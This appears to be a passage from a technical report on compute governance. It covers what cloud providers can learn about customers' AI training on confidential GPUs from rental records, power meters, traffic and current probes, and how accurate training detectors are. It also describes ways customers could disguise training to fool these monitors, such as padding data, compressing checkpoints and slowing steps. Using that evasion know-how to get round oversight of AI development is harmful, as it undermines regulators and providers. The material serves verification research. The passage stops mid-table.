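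A power meter on the whole server also combines the draw of all its GPUs. This matters little if one customer has all eight. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release added support for several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. The total then includes power used by up to eight customers' workloads, and the provider needs a reading from each GPU to separate them.

Confidential mode itself barely changes the power signal when the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid ran the same 120-billion-parameter model on one B200 with confidential computing on and off:

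| Simultaneous requests | Power, off | Power, on | Energy per output token, on versus off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 577 W | 545 W | 2.8% lower |
| 32 | 686 W | 672 W | 0.4% higher |
| 64 | 728 W | 712 W | 0.5% lower |

The last column shows their power figures divided by the throughput figures. The GPU drew slightly less power in confidential mode because it ran slightly slower.

In confidential mode, the smaller model running on the unmodified inference program lost 39% of its throughput at 64 simultaneous requests, but power draw fell by only 21%, from 687 to 543 watts, so each token took about 29% more energy. Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that energy use is unaffected or lower in confidential mode therefore holds for power draw but not for the energy needed for a given amount of work. Training GPUs also drew less power because they spent more time waiting for encrypted traffic from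 one another.

A provider that had learned on ordinary machines how power use relates to token output could therefore estimate the output of well-configured confidential inference with little error. For unpatched software, the same calculation would overestimate the number of tokens by nearly a third. The provider can't see which version the customer is running, so it would do better to calibrate on confidential machines with several kinds of software.

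### Rentals, processor time and network traffic

Confidential mode doesn't affect the provider's own records. The provider chooses which GPUs to assign, starts and stops the virtual machine, and resets the GPUs before the next customer gets them. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill on-demand machines at intervals of between a second and an hour, and reserved ones by the day or month. They rate these records as very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. A customer could still spread a job over several accounts or providers, and each record would then be accurate but incomplete. The records also show only that a GPU was available, but a power meter can show whether it was busy, since a working GPU draws considerably more power than an idle one.

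The hypervisor can also measure the virtual machine's use of the main processor. *CloudFormer* (2025), a study that predicts how fast programs will run in a cloud, collected 103 measurements this way without looking inside the virtual machines. They included processor utilization, unused memory and counts of executed instructions. The study didn't test confidential virtual machines, where not all of these measurements would still work. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine, so it can measure the processor time used. The figure for unused memory usually comes from a helper program inside the virtual machine, which the customer controls. Whether the hypervisor can still count executed instructions depends on how Intel or AMD protects the processor's counters. These measurements are a poor substitute for GPU readings, because the processor may do very little while the GPU is busy.

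Network traffic is more informative. The provider owns the switches, so it can record how much data each server sends, where and when, even if the customer encrypts it. Heim and colleagues expect these records to help identify large training runs, in which the servers exchange a lot of data with one another in characteristic patterns but communicate little with the internet.

On the GPU generations in use today, confidential mode lets the host observe more of the traffic between servers. Network cards in ordinary AI servers can read GPU memory directly, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so data for a GPU in another server has to go through the processor's memory on both sides, including the staging buffers. The host could then observe the regular exchanges between servers in a training run. Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but didn't measure it. At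 roughly 10 GB/s per GPU, it is slow enough that few customers are likely to run large multi-server training this way.

The table covers a confidential virtual machine on a Hopper or Blackwell server with staging buffers. No published measurement from the host's side confirms the time resolutions marked "in principle".

| Signal | Who can read it | Time resolution | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
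| GPUs assigned, rental time | Provider | Seconds to hours on demand; days to months if reserved | No, but can split the job |
| Server or rack power, external meter | Provider | 10 seconds in one deployment | Only by changing the work, at some cost |
| Current to one GPU, special probe | Provider, if it can attach one | 10 million samples a second in one dataset | Only by changing the work, at some cost |
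| Server power and temperature, management controller | Provider, very likely | Not documented | Only by changing the work, at some cost |
| Power of each GPU, management controller | Unclear | Not documented | Only by changing the work, at some cost |
| Processor time of the virtual machine | Provider | Fractions of a second, in principle | Yes, with extra processor work |
| Network and storage volume | Provider | Each packet or disk request, in principle | Partly, by padding, compressing or delaying data |
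| Staging-buffer traffic | Provider | Each transfer, in principle | Partly, by combining or adding transfers |
| NVML utilization, memory and power | Customer | Tens of readings a second | Yes, can withhold or fake them |
| GPU performance counters | Nobody | None | Not applicable |
| GPU kernel profiles | Nobody | None | Not applicable |
| Standard GPU event timers | Customer, but inaccurate | Unreliable | Not applicable |

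### A training checkpoint from the outside

Storage traffic shows how much volume alone can reveal. Suppose a customer is training a model with 70 billion parameters. A common setup keeps two copies of each weight, one at 2 bytes for fast arithmetic and one at 4 bytes for precise updates. The optimizer also keeps two running averages for each weight, at 4 bytes each. To resume after a crash, the job needs all of this:

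70 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 980 GB, or roughly 1 TB.

The finished model needs only the 2-byte copy, which is 140 GB.

Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory between them, so the training state fits in one server. When the job saves a checkpoint, each GPU sends out about 122 GB, which takes at least 12 seconds at 10 GB/s per GPU. Sending the data on to storage takes about 80 seconds over a 100 Gb/s network connection. Since encryption barely changes the size, the provider sees about 1 TB leave the GPUs and then about 1 TB arrive in storage. If the customer saves once an hour, the checkpoints total more than 23 TB a day.

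A single transfer of this size is weak evidence of training, because it could also be the finished weights of a 490-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter, or a copy of a dataset. Repeated writes of nearly the same size at regular intervals are better evidence, because an inference service mostly reads its weights once and has no reason to keep saving them. If the same job also loads or exports a 140 GB file, the seven-to-one size ratio fits a full training state and the model's weights alone.

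The customer can change these numbers. Storing the two running averages at 1 byte each would cut the checkpoint to 560 GB, and compression before encryption could make the sizes less regular. The customer can also save less often, but would then lose more work in a crash.

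## How much computation can the provider infer from allocation, time and power?

A GPU has a maximum speed, and the provider knows how many GPUs a customer had and for how long. Multiplying these gives an upper limit on the computation the customer can have done:

operations ≤ number of GPUs × peak operations per second × seconds

The provider can calculate the maximum number of operations (single additions or multiplications) a customer could have run from its own allocation records and the chip's maximum speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, without any access to the machine. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting". Encryption doesn't affect this limit, because it can't make the chip faster. The total is also an upper limit for any single job, since the customer may have used the same GPUs for one large training run, several small ones or a chatbot service.

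### The ceiling for 10^26 operations

US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but people still use that threshold as a reference point.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in training. This is the "dense" rate. NVIDIA also advertises a rate twice as high, but it applies only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications because zeros appear in a fixed pattern. At the dense rate, the minimum is

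10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 28 million GPU-hours.

Real training runs don't reach the peak rate. At 40% of peak, the job takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 H100s running for about 293 days. Heim and colleagues give a larger example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second per GPU, they would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. About 38,000 of them would reach the threshold in the same time.

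The ceiling also depends on the number format, because chips multiply shorter numbers faster. The order counted integer and floating-point operations alike, without adjusting for the length of the numbers.

| GPU and format | Peak, trillion operations a second | Million GPU-hours for 10^26 at peak | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 89 | 223 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 28 | 70 |
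| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 14 | 35 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 12 | 31 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 6 | 15 |

The B200 also has a 4-bit format that doubles the rate again. A provider that doesn't know which format a customer is using has to assume the fastest one, or its upper limit on the computation may be too low. For an H100, that assumption gives 14 million GPU-hours instead of 28 million. Training in 8-bit formats is a realistic possibility, and Asad and Grunseid included it in their tests.

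The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 largely avoids this problem. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides the companies it covers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 has a total of about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 are nearly equal, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, those GPUs would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. But the rule limits capacity, which a provider can check from its allocation records, rather than the work done with it.

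### From a ceiling to an estimate

The provider can turn the ceiling into an estimate only if it knows the utilization, the share of the peak rate that the job achieved. European Union guidelines for AI developers use the same multiplication, with utilization as a fourth factor. *Thomson* (2026) applies the formula to a family of models trained on B200s. The largest took 87,842 GPU-hours, so its ceiling is 7.12 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of 10^26. The provider of those GPUs could also have calculated the ceiling, but it would have needed the developer's utilization figure to estimate the computation actually performed.

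Utilization varies a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), so 40% is a reasonable guess for a large, well-run training job. But *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% for a smaller model trained on A100s, and only 8% during training on long texts. A provider that assumed 40% would have overestimated that model's computation about twofold overall and fivefold for the long texts. The paper also predicts low utilization after the main training, when the model generates text in small batches and the GPUs often wait for one another. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of this kind of generation, so 40% is probably too high for many current training jobs.

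On ordinary machines, a provider can measure utilization. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a method that combines the GPU's clock speed with a counter showing how busy its matrix units are. The method requires no changes to the customer's software, but it needs the performance counters that confidential mode turns off.

Without utilization figures, the ceiling is more useful for ruling out an amount of computation than for confirming it. A customer that rented 5 million H100-hours can't have done 10^26 operations on them in any of these formats. One that rented 70 million may have done that many, or may have left half of the GPUs idle. The first customer could still have done more work elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, since a high rate could indicate a large training run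 even if the provider hosts only part of it.

The 10^26 threshold would also miss much of today's most advanced training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more computation than this, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less. To cover such models, a regulator would need a lower threshold. Many more customers would then have enough GPUs to cross it, so the ceiling would rule out fewer of them.

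### Does power narrow the estimate?

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might help to fill in the missing utilization figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI hardware, describes metered power as a coarse proxy that can be converted into an approximate number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how coarse it is. Their model of a GPU's power draw is simple:

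power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the GPU would draw without doing any arithmetic, including power lost to current leaking through its circuits. If the energy per operation were constant, a provider could calculate the number of operations per second by subtracting the overhead from the measured power and dividing by the energy per operation.

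The energy a GPU uses per operation varies widely. Researchers ran matrix multiplications of a fixed size on an A100, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory arrangement. They divided the GPU's total energy use in each test by the known number of operations. The combination that used the least energy, 8-bit integers that were all zero, took 0.786 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The one that used the most, 32-bit numbers chosen to flip as many bits as possible, took 19.5.

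Most of this 25-fold range comes from the number format, which alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The data values changed it by a factor of 1.88, because a chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, and they switch less when it multiplies zeros. Whether the data came from the chip's cache or its main memory changed it by only 4%. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory to matter much more for programs that spend most of their time moving data, as a language model does during decode.

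Suppose a provider knows that a customer's A100s used 50 gigawatt-hours. At these rates, they could have performed anywhere from 9 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^26 operations. If the provider also knew that all the work was in the 16-bit format FP16, which took 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, the range would shrink to between 0.8 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^26, which still includes the 10^26 threshold. The uncertainty would be smaller with ordinary data, because the lowest energy figure came from zeros, while random values took about as much energy as the worst-case pattern.

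The energy use of real models is harder to predict than that of matrix multiplications alone. The researchers also measured one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text. Each additional operation took 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules, depending on the configuration. This is more than in any of the 16-bit matrix multiplication tests, even though most of the layer's matrix multiplications used 8-bit numbers. A provider that relied on the matrix multiplication tests would therefore overestimate the number of operations in such a job.

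A provider could estimate the amount of computation more accurately if it had calibrated its readings on the customer's own model and software, but a customer in confidential mode doesn't have to disclose what it is running.

### How much computation a power reading leaves unexplained

Kimpson and colleagues mainly studied what an inspector could learn by checking a declaration of computing work against a power meter. They considered inspections of data-center operators, but a provider checking a customer's declaration would face the same problem. The inspector trusts the meter, accepts that the declared work was done, and asks how much undeclared computation could also have taken place, consistent with the energy reading.

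Beta (β) is the amount of additional work that the reading allows for, as a share of what the GPU could have done in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the GPU could have done additional work equal to 10% of its capacity. β can be greater than 1 because the additional work may be in a faster format.

Energy puts one limit on this work. The inspector doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared operations took, so it has to accept any reading up to the highest plausible amount. If they actually took the lowest plausible amount, the difference is energy that could have paid for something else. Uncertainty about the overhead adds to it. Dividing this energy by the least that an additional operation can take gives

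energy limit = [*h* × (*r*high − *r*low) + Δ*P* ÷ *F*] ÷ *r*extra

where *h* is the declared work as a share of the GPU's capacity. The additional work also has to fit into the capacity that the declared work leaves free:

time limit = (1 − *h*) × γ

β is the smaller of the two limits. The main example has declared work in FP16 and additional work in 8-bit integers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
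|---|---|---|
| *r*high, *r*low | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
| *r*extra | Lowest energy per additional operation | 0.51 pJ |
| Δ*P* | Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 W |
| *F* | Peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| γ | Peak rate for additional work, relative to *F* | 2 |

To measure the overhead, the researchers recorded the GPU's power in five idle states, from before any program had started to just after a heavy one had finished. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, and the researchers widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error. To measure the energy used by additional operations, they added known amounts of work to a ten-second period and recorded how much the total energy rose. This gives a lower figure per operation than dividing total energy by total operations, because it excludes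 the overhead power that the GPU draws with or without the extra work.

With these values, the energy limit is about 2.14*h* + 0.26 and the time limit is 2 − 2*h*. They are equal when *h* is 0.42, and both are then 1.16. This is the worst case, since at any other value of *h* one of the limits is lower. The same two expressions give these results for other amounts of declared work:

| Declared work, share of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
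|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The power reading helps most when the customer declares little work. If the customer declares none, the reading lowers the maximum undeclared computation from 2.00 to 0.26. At a declared utilization of 42%, which is about what a well-run training job achieves, the reading adds nothing, because the allocation and the declaration already limit undeclared computation to 1.16. Above 42%, the time limit is always stricter than the power limit.

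The time limit is generous, though. If a training job runs at 42% of peak, the formula treats the other 58% of the time as available for other work, even though the job spends much of it waiting for memory or for other GPUs. When Kimpson and colleagues used the speeds their own programs reached instead of the published peaks, the worst case fell to 0.91.

The formula also assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favorable value at the same time, which may be impossible on a real GPU. So the researchers compared actual runs that used nearly the same energy but did different amounts of computation. The largest difference that passed their test was 0.41 of the GPU's capacity. One of those two runs did nearly three times as many operations as the other, but this didn't show in the energy readings. The worst case for this A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

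### What would bring it down to 0.059

More information narrows the range considerably. Each row in the table adds information to the rows above it. The last column applies to a provider whose customer uses confidential mode and offers no further evidence.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst-case β | Would the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 | No |
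| The GPU's clock speed and where its data was stored | Not calculated | No |
| The energy the declared work takes, from running it again | 0.34 | No |
| Additional work takes at least as much energy as the Pythia layer | 0.071 | Can assume it, but can't check it |
| The GPU had a program and data loaded throughout | 0.059 | Probably |

Even the figure of 1.16 depends on the inspector having confirmed the number format. A provider could try to do this with performance counters or kernel profiles on an ordinary machine, but wouldn't have that confirmation under confidential computing. Without it, the declared operations could have taken anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a range 17 times as wide.

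Rerunning the declared work would replace this range with a direct measurement. Kimpson and colleagues assume an uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules per operation would remain after a rerun, based on differences of 2 to 3% among A100s of the same model. The provider has other GPUs of the type the customer used, but it would also need the customer's code and data, which confidential mode is designed to keep from it.

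Repeating the run also reveals little unless the original clock speed is known. Without it, β stays at about 1, because a GPU generally needs a higher voltage to run faster, and each operation then uses more energy. NVIDIA's driver can read the clock, but in confidential mode the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine. The researchers suggest having the GPU sign its clock readings, locking the clock, or placing an antenna near the rack to pick up the signal that the circuits emit. They consider none of these ready for use.

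The fivefold drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the additional work uses at least as much energy per operation as the Pythia layer. That layer took at least 2.53 picojoules, compared with 0.51 for multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful, so the same unexplained energy would account for about a fifth as many operations. It seems reasonable to expect useful AI work to use more energy than multiplying zeros, but the researchers measured only two configurations of one layer and don't present 2.53 as a minimum for all useful work.

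A provider could make this assumption without seeing anything inside the machine. It could also probably tell from power and traffic that the GPU wasn't cold and empty, as the last row requires. If the customer then gave it reliable evidence of the number format, but no way to repeat the work, the formula would give a worst case of about 0.39. That is clearly better than 1.16, but still more than a third of the GPU's capacity. The 0.39 figure also assumes that the declared work takes as much energy as the matrix multiplications did, and the Pythia measurements suggest that real models may take less.

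Kimpson and colleagues also consider the case where any additional work is in the same 16-bit format, which gives 0.66. They argue that nobody would train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. The argument is weaker for the H100 and B200, because they also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which developers can use for training.

### How far the A100 results carry over

All of these measurements come from A100s, the generation before the H100, and none was made in confidential mode. Encryption probably makes little difference, since Asad and Grunseid found that it barely changed the energy per token when the software was well configured. The newer chips add more uncertainty, because their energy per operation may be quite different and they offer more formats. On a B200, for example, the 4-bit peak is four times the 16-bit peak, so γ could be 4 instead of 2.

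The researchers couldn't control the A100's clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz in the tests that set the energy range. That band is too narrow to show the effect of voltage, which they estimate from published figures could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. A customer who can choose the clock speed can therefore vary the energy per operation more than the tests did, and the true worst case could be above 1.16.

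They also read energy from the GPU's own counter, through the driver. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so they used the 5% margin for power readings on much older GPUs. With the GPU in confidential mode, a provider would probably have to use an external meter, which also measures losses in the power supply and the power used by fans, processors and other GPUs. If this raised the uncertainty in the overhead from 41 to 100 watts per GPU, the formula would give a worst case of 1.34.

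The formula also does not cover a whole data center, where the customer can divide its work among many GPUs in different ways. Kimpson and colleagues leave that problem open. They also use only a job's total energy, not how its power rises and falls. In their model, this pattern adds nothing to an estimate of the amount of computation, because the energy per operation can change from moment to moment. They expect the pattern to be more informative in a model with realistic limits on how fast a GPU's power can change, and think it may also help identify the kind of work the GPU is doing.

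## Can the provider still tell training from inference?

Kimpson and colleagues found that a GPU's total energy use barely constrains the number of operations it performed. Changes in its power draw over time may still reveal what kind of work it is doing. Training and inference both include a forward pass, so to tell them apart from outside, a provider has to detect the backward pass, the optimizer update or the timing with which they repeat.

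### What training adds to the signal

Training on a passage of text takes roughly three times as much energy as reading it, because training adds a backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) treats this difference as the one thing a customer can't disguise. But the difference is per token, and the provider doesn't know how many tokens its customer has processed. Training on one million tokens uses about as much energy as reading three million.

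Averages can mislead in other ways too. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 inference configurations on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell in the range typical of training. Prefill was closest to training, while decode remained distinct. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded a small language model answering prompts on an AMD GPU, and the second or so of prefill looked very different from the two seconds of decode that followed. They concluded that no single power figure (average, median or peak) is enough to characterize a job.

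The optimizer update is easier to recognize. It goes through every weight being trained but does little arithmetic on each one, so memory speed probably limits it and the GPU briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's supply current for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* and found that this brief drop distinguishes training better than any other feature of the signal.

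Training on many GPUs causes regular drops in power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which power falls by about 30%, roughly once a second, while the GPUs combine their results. This happens on all the GPUs at the same time, so the drops should be visible on a meter for the whole building.

### Nine readings, once a second

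Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the jobs, 867 were training (421 of them deliberately disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other workloads, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They logged nine NVML readings once a second.

The researchers cut the logs into 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether its pattern repeated. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labeled each window as training or not. In the version they would deploy, one forest first separates AI from other work, and a second identifies training. The second forest uses the shape and rhythm of the readings instead of absolute levels of power and memory, so that it doesn't just learn to recognize particular models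 and chips.

The forest correctly labeled 98.2% of windows in held-out runs. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the results. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the forest on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. This is higher than the overall 98.2%, presumably because the test left out the disguised runs.

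In confidential mode, the driver answers only to the customer, so the provider has to find substitutes for all nine readings:

| NVML reading | What the provider has instead |
|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Nothing |
| Memory utilization | Nothing |
| Memory used | Nothing direct |
| Power | A server or rack meter; readings for each GPU uncertain |
| Temperature | Probably the management controller's reading |
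| Core clock speed | Nothing |
| Memory clock speed | Nothing |
| Data sent over PCIe | Staging-buffer traffic, in principle |
| Data received over PCIe | Staging-buffer traffic, in principle |

The provider can still see power and temperature in some form and could perhaps count the PCIe traffic itself, but it loses the other five. Power and temperature can be collected fast enough for this purpose. On Summit, an American supercomputer with more than 27,000 GPUs, management controllers streamed each component's power and temperature once a second, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). The data reached the operators about four seconds later without passing through the driver.

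Nobody has published the detector's accuracy with only the surviving readings. Rahman and Tajdari's appendix compares types of classifier and lengths of window, but not subsets of the nine signals. According to the appendix, each signal contributes 13 basic statistics, 117 in all, of which power and temperature supply 26. The two PCIe readings would bring that to 52. The provider would also lose some of the features that the researchers added to catch disguised training, such as the correlation between power and memory use and the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds. A provider of confidential machines therefore cannot count on the 98.2% figure. Refitting the forest on power and temperature alone would be an easy way to find out how accurate the detector is with those two signals.

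The appendix reports an encouraging test of an outside meter. The researchers plugged a desktop with a single GPU into a consumer smart plug and compared 13,571 pairs of readings from the plug and from NVML, which reports the GPU's own power draw. For 13 ordinary workloads, power at the wall was close to the NVML figure plus a constant 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. Some disguised jobs also loaded the CPU, and that extra power was visible at the wall but not in the GPU readings. Eight GPUs behind one meter would be harder to follow, and the researchers did not run their detector on the plug's data.

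### How often a flag would be right

An error rate of about 3% looks small, but its effect depends on how common training is. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, treating each job as one decision:

| Share of jobs that are training | Training jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
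| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |

The detector has the same error rates in all three rows. In the last row, 9,900 jobs are not training, and the detector wrongly flags 3.06% of them, or about 303, which is three times the number of real training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their flags were right, but 62% of their runs were training, and that share is probably lower in a cloud that mostly serves chatbots.

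If 1% of jobs are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, with no loss of detection, for nine out of ten flags to be right. The provider can lower the rate by flagging a job only when the forest is more confident, but it will then miss more training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to do this to avoid accusing legitimate customers.

Watching for longer should help too, but it is hard to know how much, because the study gives error rates by 30-second window, not by job. A day-long job contains 2,880 of these windows. Their errors probably aren't independent, since an inference service that looks like training in one window is likely to look like it in the next, and a longer observation would then repeat the mistake. If the errors were independent, three false flags in a row would be extremely rare.

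Allocation records offer a more dependable improvement. A provider that cares only about large training runs can exclude every job with too few GPU-hours to be one. If training makes up 1% of all jobs but 10% of large ones, this moves the provider from the last row of the table to the middle row without any change to the detector, provided the detector is as accurate on large jobs as on jobs overall.

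### A probe on one GPU's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured only one signal, the current in the power cable of one H200, using a clamp-on probe that they sampled ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The recordings covered each model in inference and in three kinds of training: updating all the weights, updating a small add-on set of weights, and running several batches before each update. Another 250 recordings captured 25 other conditions, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU.

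Their classifier was also a pair of random forests, using 30 features that don't depend on the absolute strength of the signal. It sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

Frequencies above 20 kilohertz (20,000 cycles a second) held less than half a percent of the signal's power in the forward and backward passes and about 1.5% in the optimizer update. The clearest differences between phases were below 200 hertz. The researchers could therefore discard most of their readings and still get 94.6% accuracy at 38,000 readings a second, 256 times fewer than in the original recordings.

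The "inference" workloads in the experiment consisted only of prefill-style forward passes, with the same batch size as in training, and generated no tokens. This isolates the backward pass and the update as the only differences between the two classes, but it is unlike a chatbot service, which spends much of its time in decode.

The researchers limited how many batches a model ran before updating, so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A larger job may not complete an update within a five-second recording. With the 15.8-second training step that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode, for example, a recording of that length would contain a complete update less than a third of the time. The provider would have to record for longer, which is easy enough once a probe is in place, but attaching a probe to each GPU in a large training server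 is harder.

### What slower meters can show

Ordinary meters are many thousands of times slower. In *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026) logged every part of a research data center in Trieste for 28 days. They read server power from the management controllers once a second, but read the power units in the racks only every 30 seconds because faster polling was unreliable.

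Regular readings can capture frequencies only up to half the sampling rate. A meter read once a second therefore shows nothing faster than 0.5 hertz, or one cycle every two seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe did not respond to anything slower than 34 hertz. The two ranges don't overlap, so the 97% accuracy is no evidence of what a provider could do with the meters it already has.

At the slow end of the range, Kimpson and colleagues studied whether a facility-wide power meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. Real training is harder to detect than a fixed rhythm because it speeds up and slows down as chips heat up or a slow GPU holds back the rest. The researchers therefore borrowed a sonar technique that follows a tone through noise as its frequency changes. It splits five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each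 frequency in each piece, and looks for the strongest sequence of frequencies that doesn't jump too much from one piece to the next.

The detector found at least 96% of training runs in five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the windows without a main training run. It needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, it found only 33%, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Averaging each reading over a full second hurt detection just as much, even with frequent readings, because it almost completely smooths out a one-second rhythm.

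| Instrument | Readings | Fastest rhythm it can follow | Result for training versus inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack power unit, Trieste | One every 30 seconds | One cycle a minute | Untested |
| Management controller, Trieste | One a second | One cycle every 2 seconds | 33% of training found in simulation at this speed |
| Facility meter, simulated | Two or more a second | One or more cycles a second | At least 96% of training found |
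| Probe on one GPU | 38,000 to 10 million a second | 19,000 or more cycles a second | 92–97% accuracy |

Of the approaches in the table, the facility meter suits confidential machines best. It needs nothing from the GPU, the driver or the customer, and a meter that takes a few readings a second is inexpensive. But the power readings in this study are simulated, because operators of large facilities keep their measurements private. The model of training comes from earlier work that draws on published measurements. The model of inference had to be built for the study and has not been compared with real services.

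Another doubt is that real training steps can be slower than the simulation assumes. It uses between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and the detector searches from 0.3 to 1.7. Asad and Grunseid measured a 15.8-second step, or 0.063 steps a second, which is far below the search range. Their mixture-of-experts model ran at 0.42 steps a second. That is slower than the simulation's ordinary training runs, but the detector also found runs that had been slowed to about 0.35 to disguise them. The detector can search lower frequencies if it analyzes longer stretches of data. The meter can also take readings less often when steps are slow, and one reading a second would be plenty to follow a 16-second step. A provider would want to know how long its customers' training steps usually are before choosing a meter.

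The detector also picks up repetition from sources other than training. Servers that only run prefill under steady load may produce a similar rhythm, and so may a large batch of documents going through a model overnight. In one A100 that the researchers measured, power management caused an oscillation at around 0.4 hertz.

### A detector that knows only the declared work

All of these detectors look for signs of training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubted that coarse signals such as power would be enough to detect it, because an operator could accept a slowdown of, say, 20% to make its training look like inference. They suggested recording the power pattern of approved work while an inspector reviews the code. Afterward, the inspector would need only the power readings to check that the pattern still matched.

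Kimpson tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, at about 200,000 readings a second, while it ran a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. He fitted a detector only to recordings of this work, with no examples of training. The detector scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared recordings and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score too high.

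On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training inside ordinary inference, the shortest of them about five seconds long. The detector found all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, most likely left over from the previous episode.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. The test day also contained no prefill, the part of inference most easily mistaken for training.

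An alarm from this detector means the GPU is doing something the customer didn't declare. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged runs that carried out every step of training but then discarded every update. A provider can therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask the customer what has changed.

If the reference recording is incomplete or contains hidden training, the detector can miss later training. This is a serious problem in confidential mode because the provider can't look inside the machine to confirm that the customer ran only declared work during the recording. References also become outdated. In a small side experiment, a detector using a reference from one four-minute stretch flagged 29% of normal decode on other days. Kimpson's main detector kept working over five days because its reference came from several sessions.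 A cloud customer that changes its models and software every few weeks would have to keep making new recordings.

### When the customer disguises its training

All of the researchers also tried to hide training from their own detectors. The results depend heavily on whether the detector was fitted to the disguise beforehand. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then refitted the detector. It caught every disguise it had been fitted to. It caught most of the others more than 90% of the time, but the rate fell to 43% for the hardest, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector.

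| Study | Detection of disguised training | Conditions |
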